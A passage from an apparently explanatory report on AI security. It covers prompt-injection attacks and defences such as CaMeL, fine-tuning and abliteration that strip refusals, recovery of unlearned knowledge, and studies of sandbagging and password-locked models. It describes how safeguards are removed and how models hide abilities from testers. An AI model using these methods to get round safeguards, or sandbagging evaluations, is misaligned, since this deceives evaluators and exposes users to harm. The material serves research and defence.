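| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 7% |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | 17% |

Anthropic's models came close behind Google's, and open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. By the same conversion, the competition's range of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt would become 7% to 74% over 15 attempts. The two sets of attacks differ, so comparing the results doesn't show whether models have improved since March.

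Gray Swan has commercial ties to companies whose models it judges. It sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection, so business ties evidently don't guarantee a good score.

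### When the attacker adapts

The easiest defence is to add wording to the prompt, for example to mark which text to trust or to repeat the user's request after the fetched text. Providers can also train a model to rank its sources of instructions, or to ignore commands in fetched text. A third option is a classifier that scans fetched text for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

Designers usually test such defences on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with attacks tailored to each one. Their software wrote a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to write better ones. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

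| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | over 95% for each |
| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for the others |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the others |
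| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | 100% for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaks. The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they differ greatly from earlier results. On the standard attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks for agents, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1%. MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. The detectors failed partly because many successful attack texts looked like ordinary workplace notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate email.

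Defenders can fairly object that these conditions favour the attacker. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, however much computation that took. They also gave their software the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger sending an email wouldn't see. But a patient attacker could practise on his own account with the same product, and the human participants succeeded in every scenario they tried with only limited feedback. On a subset of those scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

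Companies also reply that they don't rely on any single defence. Google, for instance, trains its model to resist injected instructions and also places security reminders around the prompt. Nasr and colleagues still got past combinations of several detectors, but they agree that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. Detectors that stop most such attacks seem worth having, as long as the operator doesn't give the assistant powers that would be safe only if the detectors never failed.

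Asking the user before a sensitive action is a defence that doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack. *PACE* (2026), which proposes its own defence, describes an earlier system called RTBAS that asks the user when its automatic checks can't establish that an action is safe. In the email case, a question that included the stranger's address would probably protect the customer. It would help less if the assistant asked her about every message and she got used to clicking "yes". Asking wouldn't help with a false summary, because there would be no action for her to approve.

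### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, assumes that injected text may fool a model and limits what a fooled model can do. It uses two models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design with an example much like the email case.

The customer's request goes to a privileged model, which sees her words and a description of the tools but none of her emails. It writes a plan, in a restricted form of the programming language Python, that amounts to three steps:

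1. Fetch the recent emails.
2. Have the quarantined model find the accountant's address in them.
3. Send the March invoice to that address.

The quarantined model reads the emails but has no tools and can return only the requested data, in this case an address. The interpreter carries out the steps. It labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels against rules called policies before each tool call.

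If the stranger's email asks the assistant to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model may be fooled, but the plan has no step that forwards the inbox and the quarantined model can't add one. CaMeL's main guarantee, called control-flow integrity, is that outside text can affect which of the plan's existing branches the interpreter follows but can't create new ones. Unlike a low attack success rate, this guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is.

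Now suppose the email claims to come from the accountant and gives the stranger's address as his new one. The quarantined model returns that address, and step 3 would send the invoice there without departing from the plan. Only the policies can prevent this. The label shows that the address came from an untrusted email, so a rule that invoices may go only to people in the customer's address book would stop the message. The rule would also stop it if the accountant really had a new address, so someone has to decide how strict the rule should be.

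The guarantee has other limits. Injected text can still distort a summary that the quarantined model writes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that secrets could leak through a program's running time, and calls for a machine-checked proof that private data can't reach public outputs without permission.

CaMeL also makes an assistant less capable. Its planner can't see the emails, so a request to "do whatever my accountant asks" gives it very little to plan with. On AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's creators, describe the loss in completed tasks as comparatively modest, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls performance comparable to that of an unprotected system. A plan may also fail at its last step, wasting the work done on the earlier ones, because CaMeL checks its policies only when it reaches each tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues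 reduce this waste by checking some rules before the plan starts and asking the privileged model to repair a plan that breaks them.

CaMeL's creators designed it for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its protection can fail when several agents work together. They used CaMeL to protect three agents: one read a database, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The task was to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database didn't alter the plans of the database agent or the coordinator. But the coordinator included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's privileged model treated the request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

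Their remedy is to pass instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the remedy. Agents again completed fewer tasks with the remedy, though the loss was smaller for the most capable models. Without the attack they also built to target the gap between agents, the 0.2% might have looked like near-perfect security.

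## Fine-tuning and weight editing that remove safeguards

A jailbreak has to work again in every new conversation, but someone who can train a model further or edit its weights can weaken its refusals once and then ask for whatever they like in plain words. A business that fine-tunes a model just to make it a better assistant can also weaken its refusals by accident.

### Ten examples for twenty cents

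Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested both cases on two models current at the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

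| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

Each harmful example paired a request with an answer that complied, and none of the examples appeared in the test. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten of them cost less than $0.20, and training Llama 2 on ten took five updates to its weights. Ten examples weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards almost as much as 100 did.

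Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers, and fine-tuning a model for one pass through either was enough to weaken its refusals. The effect is smaller, but I'd worry about it more for a company like the bank, which has no reason to suspect that training on polite replies could make its assistant more willing to help with fraud. The categories where refusals weakened most consistently included fraud, malware, economic harm and political campaigning. Training settings more aggressive than the official guidelines generally weakened refusals further.

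### Newer models

Both of those models are now old. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, repeated the exercise on Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion weights. After five training passes through 100 harmful examples, each model complied with more than 95% of harmful test requests.

Harmless data again did less damage. Llama 3.1 complied with 1.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 14.5% after 20 passes through a set of maths problems, and 45.0% after 20 passes through a set of database queries. Because the database set was several times larger, each pass included more updates, so the comparison doesn't show that code is inherently worse for safety than maths.

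The smallest dataset so far is a single prompt, used by a Microsoft team in *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The team used a form of reinforcement fine-tuning in which a judge model rewards compliance with a harmful request, so nobody has to supply a harmful answer. This undid the safety training of 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion weights, and the models largely kept their usefulness on other tasks. Microsoft (2026) describes the prompt as relatively mild, with no mention of violence or illegal activity, but training on it made OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b more compliant in every category of a standard safety test.

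"A single prompt" understates how much training this took. The model wrote many answers to that prompt, and the judge's scores supplied most of the information. The method also requires control over the reward. Anyone with the weights has that, but a hosted customer has it only if the provider sells reinforcement fine-tuning and accepts the customer's grader. I find it hard to explain away the spread from one mild topic to every category, which suggests that a model doesn't learn a separate refusal for each kind of harm. Emergent misalignment spreads from a narrow lesson in a similar way, although it makes the model malicious rather than overly compliant.

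Microsoft advises teams to run safety tests alongside the usual capability tests whenever they adapt a model. It adds that it isn't arguing that current safety training is ineffective.

Even a weight change that lasts for only one answer can remove a model's safeguards. In test-time training, a system adjusts the weights for a few steps before answering a question and then discards the adjustment. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, measured the share of harmful requests for which at least one of ten answers was harmful. On average, it rose from 4% to 17% when models trained only on the user's question, and to 95% when an attacker supplied a few examples. For the two largest open models they tested, with 32 and 70 billion weights, the rates barely changed when the models trained only on the question but reached 78% and 94% with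 the attacker's examples. Through a commercial fine-tuning service, they fully jailbroke a model with 120 billion weights for under $2.

Counting the worst of ten answers makes those rates higher than a user would see on one try. Antonelli and colleagues did correct for another source of inflation. A model trained too much on one request can produce nonsense that an automatic judge misclassifies as compliance, which had raised some success rates by up to 13 percentage points.

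Some older attacks now work less well. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and didn't change steadily with its size. Some attacks that edit weights directly had little effect on newer open models, while harmless training data could still weaken refusals. These studies provide little evidence about the strongest closed models, because the public can't fine-tune them.

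### Why so little data is enough

A model learns most of its chemistry, programming and persuasive writing in its first round of training, from an enormous amount of text. Safety training then teaches it when to refuse. An attacker needs very little text to stop the refusals, because they only have to change whether the model answers.

The opening words of an answer explain part of this. In the earlier invented jailbreak example, safety training cut the chance of a compliant opening to 1% but left a 95% chance that the model would continue once it had begun. If ten training examples raise the chance of a compliant opening to 90%, the model gives the harmful answer about 86% of the time (0.90 × 0.95), even though the training has changed only how its answers begin.

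This explanation suggests limiting how far fine-tuning can move the probabilities of the first few tokens, which makes safeguards harder to undo, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead reports a way to make the original safety training affect more of the answer. The method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. This helped against attackers who write the opening of the answer themselves. Fine-tuning is a harder test because it can also change the later tokens.

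The other part of the explanation concerns the model's activations. Thousands of these numbers can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction is one particular combination of the numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activations that harmful and harmless requests produce in 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Adding this direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction made models answer harmful requests.

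Suppose, in a simplified case, that an activation is (3, 4) and the first number is its component along the refusal direction. Erasing that direction leaves (0, 4). The second number stays the same, which is why a model can lose its refusals and keep nearly all its other abilities. Someone with access to the weights can make the erasure permanent by editing them, without further training or examples of harmful answers. This practice is called abliteration.

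Some of Arditi and colleagues' own results show that "a single direction" is a simplification. With its refusal direction removed, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt, but with only 22.6% when given its default one, which contains safety guidelines. Text in the context could evidently still cause refusals by some other path. A similar Qwen model complied about equally often with or without its system prompt. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model it tested.

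Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing it. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a direction for each in the model's activations and showed that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while it answers. If that also holds for models with edited weights, the edit disconnects recognition from refusal but leaves the recognition and the model's knowledge intact. A host could then still detect harmful requests from the model's activations, but nobody would be checking when someone runs the model on their own computer.

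Zhang and colleagues compared the gradients from different kinds of training data, and their results may explain why harmless data weakens safeguards. Examples of refusals pushed the weights along only a few directions, while maths and code pushed them along many, and some of that push tended to work against the refusals. A bank that trains a model on its house style may therefore unintentionally weaken the model's refusals, and more so the longer it trains.

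### What a host can check

A provider that sells hosted fine-tuning can intervene before, during and after the training.

Before training, the provider can screen the customer's file, as OpenAI was already doing in 2023. A capable judge model can recognise crude attacks. When Qi and colleagues showed GPT-4 their 100 harmful examples, it gave every one the top harmfulness score. But screening examples one by one can miss a file that weakens refusals, because no single example in it may look harmful. Screening also requires the provider to inspect the customer's data, which a bank, for example, might have legal reasons to resist.

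During training, the provider can mix in safety data, which pairs harmful requests with refusals. Qi and colleagues added different numbers of these pairs to their 100 harmful examples and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture.

| Safety examples added | Harmfulness rate after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 50 | 26.4% |
| 100 | 23.0% |

Adding one refusal for every harmful example reversed most of the increase in the rate but still left it far above the original 1.8%. With the harmless Alpaca data, 500 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 lowered it no further.

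The protection also weakens as training continues. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on harmful examples with safety data mixed in, it complied with 25.4% of harmful requests after five passes and 64.7% after twenty. With the best of the four existing defences they tried, which gives extra protection to the first tokens, compliance rose from 4.6% to 26.4%.

Zhang and colleagues' own defence uses the same arithmetic as erasing a direction. Suppose a training step would move the weights by (−2, 5), where the first number is movement along the safety direction and a negative value means less safety. The method changes the step to (0, 5), so the model still learns the customer's task. They report that this preserves task performance and recovers nearly all of the original safety, even with harmful training data. However, these results come from their own tests, and the older defences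 presumably also did well when their inventors tested them.

After training, the provider can put harmful requests to the finished model and withhold it if it complies too often. Antonelli and colleagues suggest a cheaper check that compares the model's perplexity on a private set of harmful answers before and after training. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text, and it is the exponential of the average loss per token:

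perplexity = e^loss

If the loss on those answers falls from 3 to 2, perplexity falls from about 20 to about 7, which means the training has made them much more likely. The provider can then hold the model back. The researchers found that this check caught their own basic attacks with few false alarms, but they doubt that it would withstand attackers who adapt to it.

If a harmful model passes these checks, the host can still keep its classifiers around it.

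### Thousands of altered models

With open weights, there is no host to do any of this. Abliteration once needed some expertise, but free software now automates it. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that its journalists had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware (carried in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). In tests by the Financial Times and the AI security company Alice, altered models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

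Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the software, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and downloads are a poor measure of the number of people involved.

Counts from the model-sharing site Hugging Face don't depend on him. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from the same month, found over 6,000 abliterated models listed there, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July, but that count includes other labels for models without safeguards, so the two numbers don't show how fast the total grew over the summer. Many entries are probably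 near-copies of one another, but the increase since 2024 is too large to be an artefact of counting. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) had already found a growing number of such models among 8,608 repositories on the site.

By September 2026, people no longer needed to run the software or the model themselves. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers altered versions of open models, including the Chinese model GLM-5.3, through a browser or an API. Gizmodo reports that the company dates from 2025 and that the launch was of its latest model. Unlike a model people run themselves, a hosted service has a provider that can keep logs and close accounts. This company lets customers add their own guardrails and says it is working on preventing violence, but it had no robust identity checks at the time.

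Security researchers have legitimate reasons to want such models. A company that tests its own defences may need a model that will imitate a criminal, and SC Media reports that some security firms find the altered models useful for this, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that police might use one to simulate possible attacks. He was more worried about the tone of some altered models, which cheerfully encourage a user who proposes building a bomb. Weidmann defends his software on political grounds, objecting to a few companies deciding what is acceptable and arguing that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful.

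Evidence of actual misuse is mostly anecdotal. NPR cites a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended Weidmann's software to someone who wanted to make scam calls. The developers of open models can't provide better evidence, because they never see what people ask a downloaded copy.

Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its own rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it doesn't release versions it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. GitHub, which hosts the software, bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that people could misuse, because of its educational value. According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging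 Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others up.

Google and Meta both rely in their replies on testing before release. That makes sense only if the testers assume that someone will remove the safeguards, because with a popular open model someone will, possibly on release day.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make safeguards survive in the hands of someone who has the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called TAR in 2024. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe how it works. During safety training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful data, checks how harmful the attacked copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack achieves less. Roughly, training minimises

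loss = [average harmfulness after a simulated attack] + λ × [loss on ordinary text]

where λ sets how much the developer cares about keeping the model useful.

SEAM, a 2025 defence against harmful fine-tuning, adjusts a model's weights so that the gradient towards harmful answers points away from good performance on ordinary tasks. Training the model to be harmful should then make it bad at everything.

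Both methods assume that the attacker will fine-tune. Kuo and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B with each defence and tested it against two attacks that involve no training: removing the refusal direction and writing the opening of the model's answer. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on three standard test sets before and after they removed the refusal direction.

| Test set | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
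|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made almost no difference on two of the three sets. This is unsurprising, because only training the model triggers its trap, and these attackers didn't train the model.

TAR did better, but it is unclear by how much. The paper's summary describes success rates that start below 10%, but the rate for TAR on HarmBench started at 29%. One table puts TAR's rates after the attack at 33% on HarmBench and 62% on AdvBench, while a second puts them at 77% and 68% for what the paper describes as the same search. All the figures after the attack also favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as successful if the model complied under any of them. A much smaller search still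 achieved most of the full success rate.

Writing the opening of the answer raised the undefended model's rate on HarmBench surprisingly little, from 7% to 11%, whereas a supplied opening could remove nearly all of Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals. The tests aren't comparable in detail, but refusals apparently depend on the first few words far more in some models than in others.

Kuo and colleagues then added simulated removal of the refusal direction to the defences' training, which reduced the attacks' success rates by 10% to 20%. This is a small improvement for a defence that attacks had beaten at least 90% of the time. The defences also generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions. Li, Liu and colleagues also found that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks at another. I wouldn't conclude that tamper resistance is impossible, but a developer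 shouldn't rely on a defence tested only against the attack it was built for when deciding to release a dangerous model.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A more drastic remedy is to limit what the model knows, so that it has less dangerous knowledge to give out if someone removes its refusals. The developer removes documents on, say, biological weapons from the initial training text so that the model never learns the subject well. O'Brien and colleagues studied this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). According to NPR's summary of the early research, such filtering can reduce how often a model gives out information that someone could use for harm.

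In principle this should hold up better than refusal training, because removing the refusal direction can't bring out a fact that isn't in the weights. An attacker would have to teach the model the missing subject, which requires the right documents and presumably far more than ten examples. Someone who already has the documents could also paste them into the context, although they would need the model less.

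OpenAI filtered dangerous material from the training data of its gpt-oss models, according to The Irish Times. Yet gpt-oss-20b was among the 15 models that Microsoft's single prompt made compliant. These facts are compatible because filtering affects what a model knows, while the safety test measured what it would attempt.

Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that a model without such knowledge might be "naive" and fail to notice when someone was using it for malicious purposes. The International AI Safety Report, as cited by NPR, says that the features behind useful applications in medicine and research can also serve harmful ones, so filtering may make a model less useful to honest users. Filtering also works only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge. A model that can write a good email can write a convincing scam email,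 and no developer is going to filter out the ability to write emails.

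## What prompting and fine-tuning reveal about capabilities and hidden behaviour

A developer that filters a model's training data or trains the model to refuse requests still has to find out what it can do when outsiders prompt or fine-tune it. Elicitation is the attempt to bring out a model's full ability, or a behaviour it doesn't normally show. Testers use the same two methods for elicitation, but prompting and fine-tuning provide different kinds of evidence.

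### What a failed prompt proves

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the bank's model can find security flaws in software. As with jailbreaks, a success would show that it can, but a failure might only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way.

Bayes' rule shows how little a failure may mean. Say the tester starts out thinking the model is as likely as not to have the skill, and her prompts would bring it out 60% of the time if it did. After a failure,

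P(skill | failure) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 29%

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and her prompts fail to reveal it. If her prompts would reveal the behaviour 60% of the time when it is present, her estimate should fall to about 29%. If they would reveal it only 10% of the time, her estimate should fall only to about 47%, so she has learned almost nothing. In practice she doesn't know whether the right detection rate is 60% or 10%.

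*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, where "reasonable" rules out prompts that supply the skill themselves. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words like a professional, but could not include a French dictionary. A capability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know a prompt that works. It is hard to show that a model does not possess a capability, because a reasonable prompt that nobody has tried might elicit it.

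Some capabilities are hidden by accident. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that certain models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, so a tester who did the same would have underestimated those models. Sandbagging, in which a model scores below its real ability on a test, is more worrying. It can happen because someone trained the model to do it or because the model has learned to behave differently when tested.

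### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that none of the tester's prompts did. But if the score rises after fine-tuning, the model may have learned the skill during training.

Whether a skill was taught or revealed may not matter much to a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, since an attacker can use either kind. The distinction matters more for estimating the resources an attacker would need. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, because doing so can take very little data and computing. The distinction also matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model was sandbagging, since a model can't hide a skill it never had.

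A model with a latent skill and a model without it can start from the same score, and both can improve as the training data grows. Experimenters can't tell them apart from scores alone, so they look at what the model could have learned from the training.

The simplest way to check whether training revealed a skill rather than taught it is to use very little data. One worked example can't contain much chemistry, so a large gain on many different chemistry questions suggests that the model already knew the chemistry. Another check is to train on something unrelated to the test. A third is to give the same training to a control model that lacks the skill. If the suspect model rises from 40% to 65% and the control from 40% to 50% (invented figures), ordinary learning could explain about 10 points of the suspect's gain, but not the other 15. This comparison works only if the control would learn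 from the data as readily as the suspect.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train a model without human labels. The method matched or exceeded training with human labels on a variety of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. Because the model wasn't given the right answers, most of the gain presumably came from what was already in its weights.

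### Models locked with a password

Natural cases of hidden ability are hard to study because nobody knows the model's true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password gives the true ability, so experimenters can measure how much of it a tester recovers without the password.

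Researchers locked models of about 7 billion weights so that they hid their ability in programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers. When the task required a long answer, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a whole solution.

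Fine-tuning on one part of a locked subject also usually restored performance on the rest. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, training on one could unlock the other, even when the two had different passwords. Fine-tuning on a subject that was never locked worked much less well.

When the training demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their real ability, however many demonstrations they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens a safety test of Claude 3, in which Anthropic used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise for any model that is more capable than the source of its demonstrations.

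Testers who can't write good answers may still be able to recognise them. In one experiment, the locked model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. The training recovered most of the ability in programming and code criticism. In mathematics, it did badly when the locked model was imitating one that could hardly do mathematics, because there were too few correct answers to reward. A model that gets one answer in 100 right will produce about six correct answers per round, while one that gets one in 100,000 right will probably produce none in all 50 rounds, or 32,000 attempts.

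These locks may be easier to remove than natural ones. The experimenters had trained each model to do the task well and then to hide that skill, so the skill was probably still easy to recover. As a check, they built small models that had the lock from the start of training. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, which is still not much.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) also used password-locked models. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), Hofstätter and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on a few examples was effective, and that training a model not to refuse could also bring out locked abilities. The second finding did not hold in Taylor and colleagues' own experiment, described below.

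### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge of a subject from a model's weights. It is a more realistic test than a password because developers have proposed it as a safeguard.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama 3 8B. They saved each model at eight points during training and added one published model, for 65 models in all. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five attacks through the prompt and six that tampered with the weights or activations. The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions that some of the models answered correctly. Random guessing would get about 25% right.

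| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester using only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of the suppressed capability. This took at most 16 weight updates and 128 examples, and a single update raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR, the tamper-resistance method from the previous section, resisted fine-tuning best, but it had damaged the model so badly that its writing was often not fluent.

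On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what prompts could do, including ones nobody has thought of yet. They tested this on attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65 models. The estimate is useful even if the provider never releases a model's weights. However, the models were all versions of one small model, and the five exceptions show that fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to match every attack.

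The two main fine-tuning attacks trained the models on biology papers, so they could have retaught some of the biology instead of only revealing knowledge that remained in the models. The recovery was so fast that reteaching is unlikely to be the full explanation. Che and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, and the models that regained more biology this way tended to be the ones from which prompt attacks extracted more.

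Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a cleaner test. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then asked about others that nobody could infer from the first set. The fine-tuning could not have taught the models this second set, but they still recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so most of the information had remained in the weights.

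They also found that unlearning looks more robust when the model learned the facts in a late round of fine-tuning than when it learned them in pretraining. A developer who tests unlearning on facts planted for that purpose could therefore overestimate how robust it is.

### Testers against a red team

The testers in these experiments knew that the model was hiding something, but an auditor usually doesn't know this and has to avoid accusing a model that is simply mediocre. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, built a game around this problem. They based it on a blinded audit that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, and added benign models designed to look suspicious.

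A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two password-locked to underperform and three benign. A second team of the same size had to identify the locked models without knowing how the red team had made them. For comparison, it had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be benign. In the first phase, it could spend 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table gives the second team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

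| Model | What it really was | First phase | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a padded copy of the small comparison model | 95% | 95% |

The testers got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than random guessing would have done on average. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The rules rewarded high confidence, which may have inflated some of the percentages.

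Prompting caused much of the testers' difficulty. They tried a range of system prompts and looked for suspicious jumps in the score, but benign models' scores jumped too, some by more than Cedar's. Even irrelevant text, such as Bible verses, sometimes raised scores. Transcripts also misled the testers because Cedar's mistakes closely resembled those of a genuinely weaker model. The most embarrassing case was Yew, the comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The testers expected more from a model of its apparent size and read its ordinary mistakes as deliberate.

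Access to the model's internals helped less than one might hope. A probe trained to recognise deception gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but it also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. The testers didn't trust the probe enough to act on the Cedar result, which was correct.

Training was the most useful tool. The testers fine-tuned Cedar repeatedly on one correct transcript from a stronger model, a version of Claude Opus 4, and Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tasks where it had been sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks, but after the game, training on a single demonstration raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points. This method restored every locked ability when the demonstration matched the task.

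Some of those gains look more like teaching. The password improved Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, so a 35-point gain is far more than the red team had hidden. Baobab, which had no hidden abilities, gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the comparison model gained 10 on part of a reasoning test. In noughts and crosses, one demonstration brought most models close to a perfect score. A single example is usually too little to teach a skill, but here the opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated game.

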